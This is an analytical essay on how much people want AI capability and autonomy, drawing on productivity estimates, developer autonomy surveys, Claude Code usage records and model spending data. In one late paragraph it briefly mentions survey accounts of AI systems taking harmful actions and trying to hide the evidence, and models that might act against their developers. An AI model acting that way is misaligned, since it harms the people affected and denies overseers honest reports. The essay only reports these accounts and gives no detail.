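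Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa tried to interpret this figure. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the new code is as good as the old, then under a standard economic model the researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He accepts that the factor could be below 2 if a lot of the code is barely useful, but he thinks this is unlikely. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

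Cadillac tasks inflate any measure based on how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. Epoch AI had three models estimate this for code written by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent. The models estimated that on 8 percent of the days when a contributor produced code in the second quarter of 2026, the day's output would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times.

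### The extra work at Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. They also reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, so this extra work made up roughly 16 percent of their total work.

The 27 percent comes from a crude question. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five bands, the lowest being 0 to 20 percent, so nobody could answer zero. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, an employee who would have done all the same work without Claude counted as 10 percent. The survey wasn't anonymous, and about half the respondents had answered an open call on internal chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. On the other hand, the best models then were Claude Sonnet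 4 and Claude Opus 4, and later models have made many more tasks feasible.

Some of the extra work looks like unmet need. Employees mentioned tests and documentation, which are useful but tedious, and small repairs they had put off for lack of time. Anthropic calls these repairs "papercuts" and found that they made up 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks. Interactive dashboards, which employees described as nice to have, are closer to luxuries. Exploratory experiments are harder to classify, since most may lead nowhere while a few matter a great deal.

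The reasoning about apps gives a rough range for the total value of the extra tasks. They take 16 percent of a 40-hour week, or about six and a half hours. If Claude makes them five times faster, they would take about 32 hours by hand. They are worth at least six and a half hours of ordinary work, because employees could have spent the time on something else, and less than 32 hours, because nobody would do them by hand. At the bottom of that range, employees gain almost nothing from being able to do them.

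A larger case from April 2026 shows how wide the range can be. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, though they may still have been worth a lot.

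The share of extra work may also vary widely between people. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), one staff member would not have done three and a half of eight pull requests without AI. Those accounted for about 47 percent of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

All of this extra work was latent demand, so it belongs in a forecast of how much people will use AI. A forecast of what they would pay for a better model should give it less weight, because people would probably drop the least valuable tasks if the price rose. Cunningham suggests testing this by adding a short delay before each task, such as a minute of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which tasks people give up. More than half of Anthropic's respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20 percent of their work, so people who want extra output do not necessarily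 want AI to work autonomously.

### When the order fails

METR gives several reasons why the inequalities may not hold in practice. People choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also use AI on a task where it is slow because they want to learn or expect the AI to improve. It is hard to give people the right incentives to be productive, and there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

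If people are wrong about where AI helps most, uplift on old tasks can exceed uplift on new tasks. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly thinks that AI is best at documents and now writes six, which leaves two hours for four pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is still 33 percent, but uplift on new tasks is 25 percent and value rises by 22 percent. Kwa similarly suggests that researchers at Anthropic may be writing more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun.

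The assumption that twice the work is worth twice as much is also questionable. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value, and that the economists replied that their main point holds under broader assumptions. The objection matters if value means something like revenue. If doubling all of the engineer's output raised revenue by only 41 percent, the gain in the first example would be 19 percent, well below the supposed floor of 33 percent.

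The reply is sound if value means time saved in reaching a given result. Uplift on old tasks is then still a lower bound on how much AI speeds up matching the old day's result, and uplift on new tasks is an upper bound on how much it speeds up matching the new day's result. Without the doubling assumption, these two speedups may differ.

### The 17 percent estimate

METR also applied its distinction to an estimate by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken with and without AI, and the average time saving was 80 percent. They matched the conversations to O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the savings by wages and working time. They concluded that current models could add 1.8 percent a year to US labour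 productivity growth over ten years if everyone adopted them.

METR restates this as a total gain of about 17 percent. Claude is regularly used for about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and makes them five times faster. Hulten's theorem, a standard rule for adding up such gains, multiplies 11 percent by the natural logarithm of five. For savings this large, the rule in effect assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on each task. If the task mix did not change, the gain would be just under 10 percent.

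METR thinks 17 percent is probably too high, even though the use of weights from old tasks might suggest it is too low, because a single O\*NET task covers many different pieces of work. Suppose someone spends four hours a week writing documents, all of them reports that need their own knowledge. After getting Claude, they spend three hours on those reports and one on short memos that nobody used to write and that Claude makes five times faster. The records show a fivefold gain on writing documents, which still takes four hours a week, although none of the old work has become faster.

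Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people tend to bring Claude the work it speeds up most. They also could not count the time people spent checking or refining the results outside the conversation.

The *Brief #11* newsletter disputes METR's argument about different work within a task. METR's examples are translating a paragraph and writing a memo from source material. The newsletter argues that chatbots can do both from start to finish and that O\*NET tasks are already narrow. This is a fair point about translating a paragraph, but the O\*NET task METR matches to the memo also includes invoices, letters and financial statements. A fivefold gain on memos is weak evidence of a similar gain on financial statements. Because one O\*NET task can include such different work, estimates of coverage based on these tasks can also be too high.

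## What users say they want

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about work that no model can do yet, which records of AI use leave out. They can also ask how much autonomy people would allow AI, which estimates of time saved can't show. But respondents give up nothing by saying they want something, and they know only the models they have used.

### Where Microsoft's developers draw the line

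In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how much AI autonomy 448 software developers at Microsoft would accept in different parts of their work. They invited 8,000 developers and received 1,193 replies. They removed 152 incomplete replies, 59 with patterned answers (such as the same rating throughout), 98 that failed an attention check and 24 from people with no experience of AI tools. They then dropped 412 of the remaining 860, almost half, because their written answers had no real content.

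The paper dates from July 2026, but the answers are almost certainly a year older. Except for the last step, its counts are identical to those in *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a survey sent out in July 2025.

Each developer chose two or three kinds of work, such as development or quality and risk management. For each kind, the survey asked where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want AI to handle and why. The developers answered in their own words and never saw a scale of autonomy. Choudhuri and colleagues placed the answers on one afterwards, adapting five levels that the researchers Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995:

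| Level | The AI | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | has no role | decides and acts |
| 2. Decision support | suggests | decides and acts |
| 3. Consensual | acts | approves before the result takes effect |
| 4. Monitored | decides and acts | can veto |
| 5. Full automation | decides and acts | has little or no part |

Three language models from different companies applied a fixed set of rules to label 1,535 answers about particular tasks, and each answer received the majority label. The median accepted level was 3, where AI does the work but a developer must approve it. In 74 percent of answers, developers accepted that level at most. In 10 percent they accepted an optional veto, and in 16 percent they accepted full automation. The median was only level 2 for design and planning, and for what the paper calls meta-work, which includes mentoring, documentation and talking to clients.

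Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers, and their codes closely matched the models'. The rules therefore give consistent results, but they can still be wrong about what someone would accept. Coding stops at the first refusal or demand for approval, and the second question prompts everyone to name something to refuse. Both probably push the levels down. Other levels may be too high. One developer hoped that a product manager could specify a test and "AI handles it", which counted as full automation, but the developer may not have thought to mention a review.

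Choudhuri and colleagues treated answers such as "no", "nil" and "nope" as empty and excluded them. But when the question is what AI should not handle, "nope" may mean that nothing is off limits, so this step may have removed some of the people most willing to delegate.

### What more experience might change

Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did those more comfortable with risk. Choudhuri and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 26 percent of answers go beyond required approval, the odds are 26 to 74, or 0.35. One standard deviation more AI experience (a typical difference between developers) multiplies the odds by 1.29, to 0.45, or about 31 percent. For risk tolerance the ratio is 1.41, which gives 33 percent.

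These changes are modest. Two standard deviations more experience would raise the share to only 37 percent, and reaching half would take more than four. A closely related model in the paper gives the same ratio for experience, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.65, so the 31 percent could be anything from 26 to 37. The ratio also describes a change in one developer's odds. The share across the whole group would rise less, to about 29 percent by a rough calculation from the paper's figures, because developers differ so much in ways the survey did not measure.

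Developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that experience causes people to accept more autonomy. People who like delegating may use AI more and so gain more experience. Some jobs may suit AI better, which would raise both experience and acceptance. Developers who had bad results may have stopped using AI, leaving the satisfied ones to become experienced. Usage records show automatic approval rising with experience, but they have the same problem. A better test would follow the same developers over time or assign experience at random.

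In a small experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to do two short tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then let everyone choose how to do two more. Those who had used the chatbot chose it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent among those who had worked alone. Using AI can therefore lead people to use it more, at least within one session. But those who had used the chatbot were less likely to recognise that working alone would be faster, so greater willingness to use AI need not come from better judgement about it.

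### Refusals that a better model may not remove

Developers gave up less control over tasks they identified with, meaning work they enjoyed and saw as part of who they were. Each standard deviation increase in identification with a task multiplied the odds of giving up required approval by 0.78, which would lower the 26 percent to about 22 percent. A better model would not address one developer's reason for not wanting AI to write all the code for a design: "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems in programming".

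Developers who felt more responsible for a task's outcome were less willing to let AI produce the work, even subject to their approval (odds ratio 0.82). Once developers were willing to let AI produce the work, accountability no longer clearly predicted whether they would also give up approval.

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) use the same July 2025 survey to divide the refusals into two groups. Some developers refused because current tools were unreliable, and the researchers expect these refusals to become less common as models improve. Others wanted a person to make the decision and answer for it, even where they thought AI could plausibly do the work. The paper's term for this pattern is "bounded delegation", in which developers hand over only the tedious work around their craft.

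That boundary may shift. Developers were more willing to give up approval on demanding tasks (odds ratio 1.20). One developer who loved coding still accepted full automation because there was too much work to do alone. Employers also influence the decision, and a company that pays for the tools has little reason to protect a programmer's enjoyment of programming. But it does need someone to answer for failures, so accountability may outlast enjoyment as a reason to refuse automation.

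Developers may also want a much more capable system without wanting it to act autonomously. *To Copilot and Beyond* lists 22 systems that developers wanted built. One would combine weak signals from software releases, monitoring data and past incidents to warn that a change is likely to cause a failure. People find this hard because each signal looks harmless on its own. Yet the developers wanted the system to have read-only access and no authority over releases. Judging demand by how much autonomy developers accept would make it look limited here, even though the system might need a very capable model.

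Most of the other requests concern familiar annoyances. For example, 46 percent of people who gave usable answers about meta-work wanted help keeping documentation consistent with the code. This fits von Hippel's view that people can describe what bothers them more easily than a product they have never seen. The list is therefore good evidence that some latent demand exists, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

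### Which tasks workers would hand over

A survey can avoid part of the difficulty by telling people to assume that the AI works. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Together, the workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, taken from the O\*NET database. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI system to do it if the system could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job.

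Shao and colleagues treat an average rating above 3 as a positive attitude to automation, and 46.1 percent of tasks met that threshold. It is fairly strict, since 3 means "moderately" and 2 means "slightly". Only about 6 percent of tasks averaged 2 or less, and about 7 percent averaged 4 or more. On average, workers wanted at least a little automation of nearly every task and complete automation of very few. An average can hide disagreement, because a task would average 3 if half the workers wanted AI to do all of it and half wanted it to do none.

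Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do each task. The correlation between what workers wanted and what experts thought possible was only 0.17. If people wanted only what AI could already do, the correlation should have been much stronger. This is some evidence that people do not limit their wants to what current models can do, at least for familiar tasks and when the question assumes the AI will succeed. It is not conclusive, because workers may have adapted their wants to a mistaken idea of what AI can do.

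The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of usage on Claude.ai around the start of 2025. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that usage may reflect early adopters instead of wider demand. That may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without each occupation's share of employment, because a small occupation would have a small share of usage even if its workers used AI as much as they liked.

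For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers also chose a higher level of human involvement than experts thought necessary. The question was how much collaboration with the AI would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, so the answers partly reflect how good workers thought AI was, not just a wish to keep control. Their stated worries support this reading. About 28 percent expressed concern or negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of those, 45 percent doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, which better models could relieve, and 23 percent feared losing their jobs, a fear that better models could increase.

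The survey covers only old tasks, in METR's sense, and leaves out tasks that people would take up if AI made them easier. It also reflects what workers want, but their employers may automate tasks that the workers would rather keep.

### What frequent users think AI can do

Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. The survey began in April 2026, and the usage records run from mid-May to early June. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Nearly six in ten gave a higher range for 12 months ahead than for now, and over a third thought AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

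According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33 percent of respondents thought AI could already do 30 to 60 percent of their tasks alone, 14 percent thought it could do 60 to 90 percent, and about 4 percent put the share higher still. The headline does not follow from these figures, because about half of respondents chose 30 percent or more and fewer than a fifth chose 60 percent or more. The other half thought AI could do less than 30 percent of their tasks alone. By these users' own account, current models are far from good enough to take over whole tasks, though they could still be enough for people who mainly want help.

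Anthropic invited a random sample of its users but left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so people who tried Claude and found it useless are mostly missing. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent were women.

This skew biases estimates of how much more capability people need in two opposite directions. Frequent users probably have work that suits current models, so their estimates overstate how much of the whole workforce's work AI can already do and understate the room left for better models. But they are probably also keener to delegate than other people, which makes demand for further autonomy look too high. Correcting the sample could therefore lower estimates of both what AI can do now and what people would let it do.

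Usage records linked to the survey show that people who more often gave Claude whole tasks with little input also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic suggests that delegating may teach people what AI can do, or that people who already think highly of AI may delegate more. If the first explanation is right, those who seldom delegate probably underrate AI, as Denrell's theory would predict. The survey can't separate the two explanations, for much the same reason that Microsoft's survey can't show the effect of experience.

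When asked to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years, over half of respondents hoped to work with AI on things they found meaningful. Just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and many evidently wanted both. These hopes resemble bounded delegation, although the respondents use AI far more than most people. The hopes don't show how capable an AI system would have to be, since collaborating well on difficult work may take more capability than doing simple work alone.

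### How far to believe reported gains

In some surveys, users report how much AI already helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR from February to April 2026 reported a threefold gain in speed but a smaller gain in value. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked about value in three ways, which produced somewhat different medians. One question was how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI.

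One of the value questions also covered the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents therefore thought the value of their work with AI had risen by about half in a year, but expected it to rise by only a quarter in the next. They may have expected progress to slow, misremembered the earlier gain, or found it hard to imagine what they would do with a better model. The suspected bias would cause the last of these, but the forecast alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

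METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew that people in METR's early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven respondents who had put the gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both respondents had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

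Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may well have unusual views on it. The answers to METR's different questions were broadly consistent with each other, but that doesn't show they were accurate.

Yu and colleagues measured such errors directly in three preregistered studies of 2,691 people in total. In one, people predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds on short tasks such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you note. Others who did the tasks saved an average of 7.5 seconds, which was not reliably different from zero. On the easier versions, people who used AI took ten seconds longer than those who didn't, partly because writing the prompt took time.

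People overestimated the benefit of using AI, but their stated preferences were too low as a forecast of how often they would use it. Asked how they would prefer to do such tasks, they chose AI for 33 percent of them. A separate group that did the tasks with a chatbot on the same page used it for 47 percent. On the easier versions, the shares were 20 and 38 percent.

Neither error can be used as a correction factor for longer work. Every task took less than five minutes, so writing the prompt took up much of the time, which it would not in a week-long project. The chatbot used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A single prompt counted as use, even if someone only wanted to check an answer. The comparisons were between groups, so they can't show how wrong any one person was. They do show that people may use AI a lot without getting much from it, so forecasts of use and of value need different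 corrections.

### When saying yes is free

People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared stated and actual payments using 83 observations from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so in a typical case people said they would pay about a third more than they did. A few very large ratios, the highest being 25, raised the mean to 2.60.

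The bias grew with the amount stated. In the simplest model, there was almost no bias at $10, but people who said $32.50 would actually pay about half that. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a larger bias for more valuable products and for specialty goods, and an advanced AI agent could well be both.

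This matters for a METR result in which the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Halving that would still leave about 15 percent, but there is no good reason to think two is the right factor. The stated values in Murphy and colleagues' data went no higher than about $300, whereas 29 percent of a technical worker's monthly pay could be thousands of dollars. METR itself considers the evidence weak, partly because employers receive much of the benefit of AI at work. It suggests a better test, in which some respondents actually lose access for a month.

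Hypothetical bias is harder to apply to questions about autonomy. Someone who says they would pay $50 is ignoring one main cost, the $50. Someone who says they would let AI work unsupervised may be ignoring the mistakes it could make, but someone who insists on approving everything may be ignoring the hours that would take, since neither has to live with their answer. Overlooking the mistakes makes demand for autonomy look too high, while overlooking the hours makes it look too low. We can't tell from the payment studies which error is larger.

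Hypothetical bias also affects only the systems a survey describes, whose value people may overstate. Respondents can't value an agent that nobody has mentioned to them, so the survey misses any demand for it. Discounting every answer by half would at best correct the overstatement, without revealing the missing demand.

Users probably overstate both the gains from AI and what they would pay for it. They will probably accept somewhat more autonomy than they say, since people use AI more than they predict and heavy workloads make them more willing to give up control. The Microsoft figures suggest that more experience alone would not raise their stated limits on autonomy by much. The largest uncertainty is about work that people don't think to mention, and asking more people the same questions would not reduce it.

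None of these questions is about whether people would delegate to an untrusted model, meaning one that might act against its developers' intentions. When workers say they distrust AI, they mostly mean that it makes mistakes. A model could stop making those mistakes and still be untrusted, and these surveys tell us little about how many people would then object. METR's survey collected accounts of AI systems taking harmful actions and trying to hide the evidence, but METR has not yet analysed them.

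## What usage records show and leave out

Usage records have one advantage over surveys, because people who let an AI system work alone have to live with the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two kinds of records. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Each tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link one action to the next, so it could not tell how long an agent had worked or whether anyone checked the result later. The second came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work was programming.

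Software engineering also made up nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Counting calls somewhat exaggerates software engineering's share, since an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single reminder. Even so, the records contain little evidence about fields such as law and medicine, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort than running a test.

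### Short turns and long turns

Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

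Anthropic thinks a flat median is to be expected in such a fast-growing product, because new users supervise Claude more closely. Suppose newcomers' turns last 40 seconds and experienced users' turns last 60. If enough newcomers arrive to keep the ratio between the two groups constant, the overall median won't change, even though each user's turns get longer over time. Faster models also shorten turns. But the median would also be flat if nobody's habits had changed. Tracking a separate median for each group of users who joined in the same month would settle whether they had.

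The median also gives close supervision a lot of weight, because someone who hands over a 45-minute job at once adds one turn to the records, while someone who has Claude do it in 45-second steps adds sixty. Long turns are therefore a better place to look for latent demand. Each one suggests that someone had a long piece of work and was willing to hand it over. By von Hippel's reasoning, these users may have needs that others will have later, though long turns don't show how many others.

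Some turns probably run long because Claude is having trouble rather than because the task is ambitious. Seventeen percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 99.9th percentile of turn length also fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, and because the user base had doubled by mid-February. Growth alone could cause a fall, since if the number of turns doubles and none of the new ones is long, the new 99.9th percentile is the old 99.8th.

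*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who publish their logs. About 69 percent of the sessions are from Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The programmers are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

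Users can let an agent write all the code while giving it fairly little autonomy. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that the programmer kept rose from under 20 percent to over half. Yet users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, usually to correct the agent or report a failure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

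### Whether users change or cautious users leave

In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic infers that people stop approving each step and instead watch, stepping in when something goes wrong. (By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.)

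Only people who keep using Claude Code reach 750 sessions, though. If 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do, and 16 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 24 of the 80 do, then the share who auto-approve rises from 20 percent of new users to 40 percent of those who reach 750 sessions. The entire increase could come from people leaving if auto-approvers were about 2.7 times as likely as other users to get that far.

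That is plausible. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the study appeared took almost five a day, including weekends. Approving every action by hand would make that pace hard to keep up, so auto-approval may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Setbacks also discourage some people more than others. In Anthropic's later study, people its classifier rated as novices abandoned 19 percent of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

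In its March economic report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude.ai, its chat service, at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work on a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over outright. Anthropic had previously suggested the opposite. It also acknowledges that it can't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

The first 50 sessions of the people who later reached 750 would show which explanation is right. If these people were already auto-approving 40 percent of the time, the curve comes from other users leaving. If they started near 20 percent, their habits changed. Probably both happen, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time and some people would have needed a while to decide they didn't want to be asked.

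### Forty-two minutes against five hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, which means it could complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Anthropic cites this estimate alongside a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The turn is about a seventh as long as the time horizon, but that ratio may not show how much of the available autonomy people use.

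METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spent running. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn could contain work that would take a person seven hours, which is longer than the time horizon. If Claude spends 30 of those minutes waiting for tests to finish, the turn contains only two hours' worth of a person's work. A turn also ends whenever Claude asks a question, so one long task may take several turns.

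The standards of success differ as well. A model that fails half the time may be fine for an experiment that is easy to repeat, but a user who needs nine in ten results to be right can delegate only shorter tasks. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, so no one has to repair any damage the model causes. Baumann and colleagues compare their 55-minute turn with a more recent METR estimate of 12 hours, and that comparison has the same problems. It would be fairer to estimate how long a person would need for the work in each session and compare that with the length of task the model completes as reliably as its users require.

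### Two readings of the deployment overhang

Anthropic has other evidence for a deployment overhang. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving existing models more autonomy. When Anthropic staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

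The staff figures are weak evidence of an overhang, because Claude improved over those months. People may have stepped in less because the new models needed less help, which doesn't mean the old ones could have managed with less. The steady growth in long turns is better evidence, although improvements to Claude Code may explain part of it. Anthropic's two studies of Claude Code turns and sessions also cover only interactive use. Non-interactive use, such as runs that a script starts, is a substantial share of activity, according to the later study. People probably grant more autonomy than these figures suggest, so the overhang is probably smaller.

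If the overhang is real, it could mean that users have more capability than they need. Their work comes in short pieces, they like to steer, and a model that could run alone for hours would have nothing to do for most of that time. This would support Raffel. It could also mean that users' habits lag behind what they would want. They learned to work in small steps with weaker models and have not found out that they could stop, so a lot of work stays in their own hands. (A company such as ExxonMobil, which deliberately permits less than an agent can do, fits neither reading well.)

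A smooth rise in long turns favours the second reading for the people with the longest turns, since they evidently had longer work to hand over before a new model prompted them to. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. The average rose by about a third or more for each of building, fixing and operating software. People who already had all the capability they needed would have had less reason to bring more valuable work, though the estimates are rough and the users changed over the period.

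*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would lead them to grant coding agents more autonomy. In 66 percent of the coded answers, developers wanted more reliable agents that would get the work right, check it and remember the project. In 59 percent, they wanted agents with firmer limits, more visible actions or mistakes that were easier to undo. The answers about reliability suggest that models aren't yet capable enough for the autonomy these developers have in mind. The answers about control suggest that some developers could grant more autonomy with better controls, even without a better model. But the question prompted developers to name a condition, so the answers can't show how many are content with the autonomy they already grant.

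To separate the readings, researchers need to know about work that people still do by hand. Baumann and colleagues' data offers a start. In a quarter of their sessions, the programmer wrote all the committed code while an agent was available to answer questions or handle routine chores. Researchers could give a current model the same starting files and goal, then ask the programmer to judge the result:

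- If the model usually fails, there is no overhang for that work.
- If it succeeds and the programmer would still rather write the code, the programmer has more capability than they want to use, or doesn't trust it, and would have to say which.
- If it succeeds and the programmer starts handing over such work in the following months, habit was the obstacle.

### Agents people build and tasks they bring

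Chat records mix casual experiments with work that people rely on AI to do. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for a stronger sign of commitment in skill files, written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. They took about 888,000 of these files from public GitHub projects and measured how close each description was in meaning to nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. They then averaged the scores for each of 748 occupations.

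An occupation's score on the skill-file index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of what AI could technically do in that occupation, but only 0.26 with a measure of how much people used Claude for it. If skill files show what people want to delegate, chat records are a poor guide to it. But the gap could have more mundane causes. The skill-file index and the capability measure both depend on the wording of O\*NET tasks, which may make them agree. The Claude measure is at or near zero for at least half of the occupations, which leaves little variation to correlate with. Also, a published skill file isn't evidence that anyone runs it regularly, and the people who publish these files are mostly technically skilled early adopters.

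The index rises with pay among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the higher-paid work in this second group may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals can control how quickly anyone turns their work into routines. If professionals do have that control, some of the most valuable latent demand would also be the least visible. But the fall may partly reflect physical work, which makes up much of what surgeons, dentists and dermatologists do, and they are among the lowest scorers. Lee and colleagues adjust for what AI tools can handle, but perhaps not completely.

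Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) compare use with capability more directly in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*. They matched about 790,000 work-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, to O\*NET tasks. They then tested an agent running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on almost 5,000 invented workplace scenarios in nine occupations. The agent completed the workflow perfectly in a larger share of scenarios than the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the logs.

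We would expect this pattern if people held work back, but the size of the gap means very little. The logs include conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the comparison is between past use and what a 2026 model can do. With more logs, more tasks would pass the threshold of four. In the capability test, Kimi wrote the scenarios, simulated the software tools and took the test, and another step used a language model as judge. Even so, the agent made only about 60 percent of the required tool calls correctly. It often planned correctly but got the details wrong, and an employer would count many of those cases as failures.

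### Which models people pay for

If current models are enough, customers should be content with cheaper ones. In its March report, Anthropic counted how often paying users chose Opus, then its strongest class of model. The investor Tunguz examined traffic on OpenRouter. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the expense management company Ramp, and a September article in Fortune (2026) both use spending data from Ramp's platform.

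| Users and period | What counts as the top | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Claude.ai accounts, February 2026 | Opus | 51% of use |
| OpenRouter, November 2025 to May 2026 | Models within 10% of the best test score | About 16% of tokens |
| Anthropic's business customers, Fable 5's first month | Fable 5 | 6% of tokens, 11% of spending |
| OpenAI's business customers, same month | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% of tokens, 23% of spending |
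| US businesses, September 2026 | Frontier models | 45% of usage, down from 53% in early August |

Estimates range from 6 to 51 percent, depending largely on who the users are and how narrowly one defines the top. The low figures are still evidence for Raffel's view. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at 11 percent two months after release. In July, businesses spent three and a half times as much on the older Opus 4.8, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduced. But Fable was expensive. Ramp's figures imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models.

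Token shares also count all work equally, whatever its value, and people tend to use the strongest models for work that pays more. In Anthropic's data, each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage raised the share of Opus by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar split on OpenRouter, where programmers used models close to the frontier while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Weaker models may be enough for translation. Most demand on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service was for models well below the frontier.

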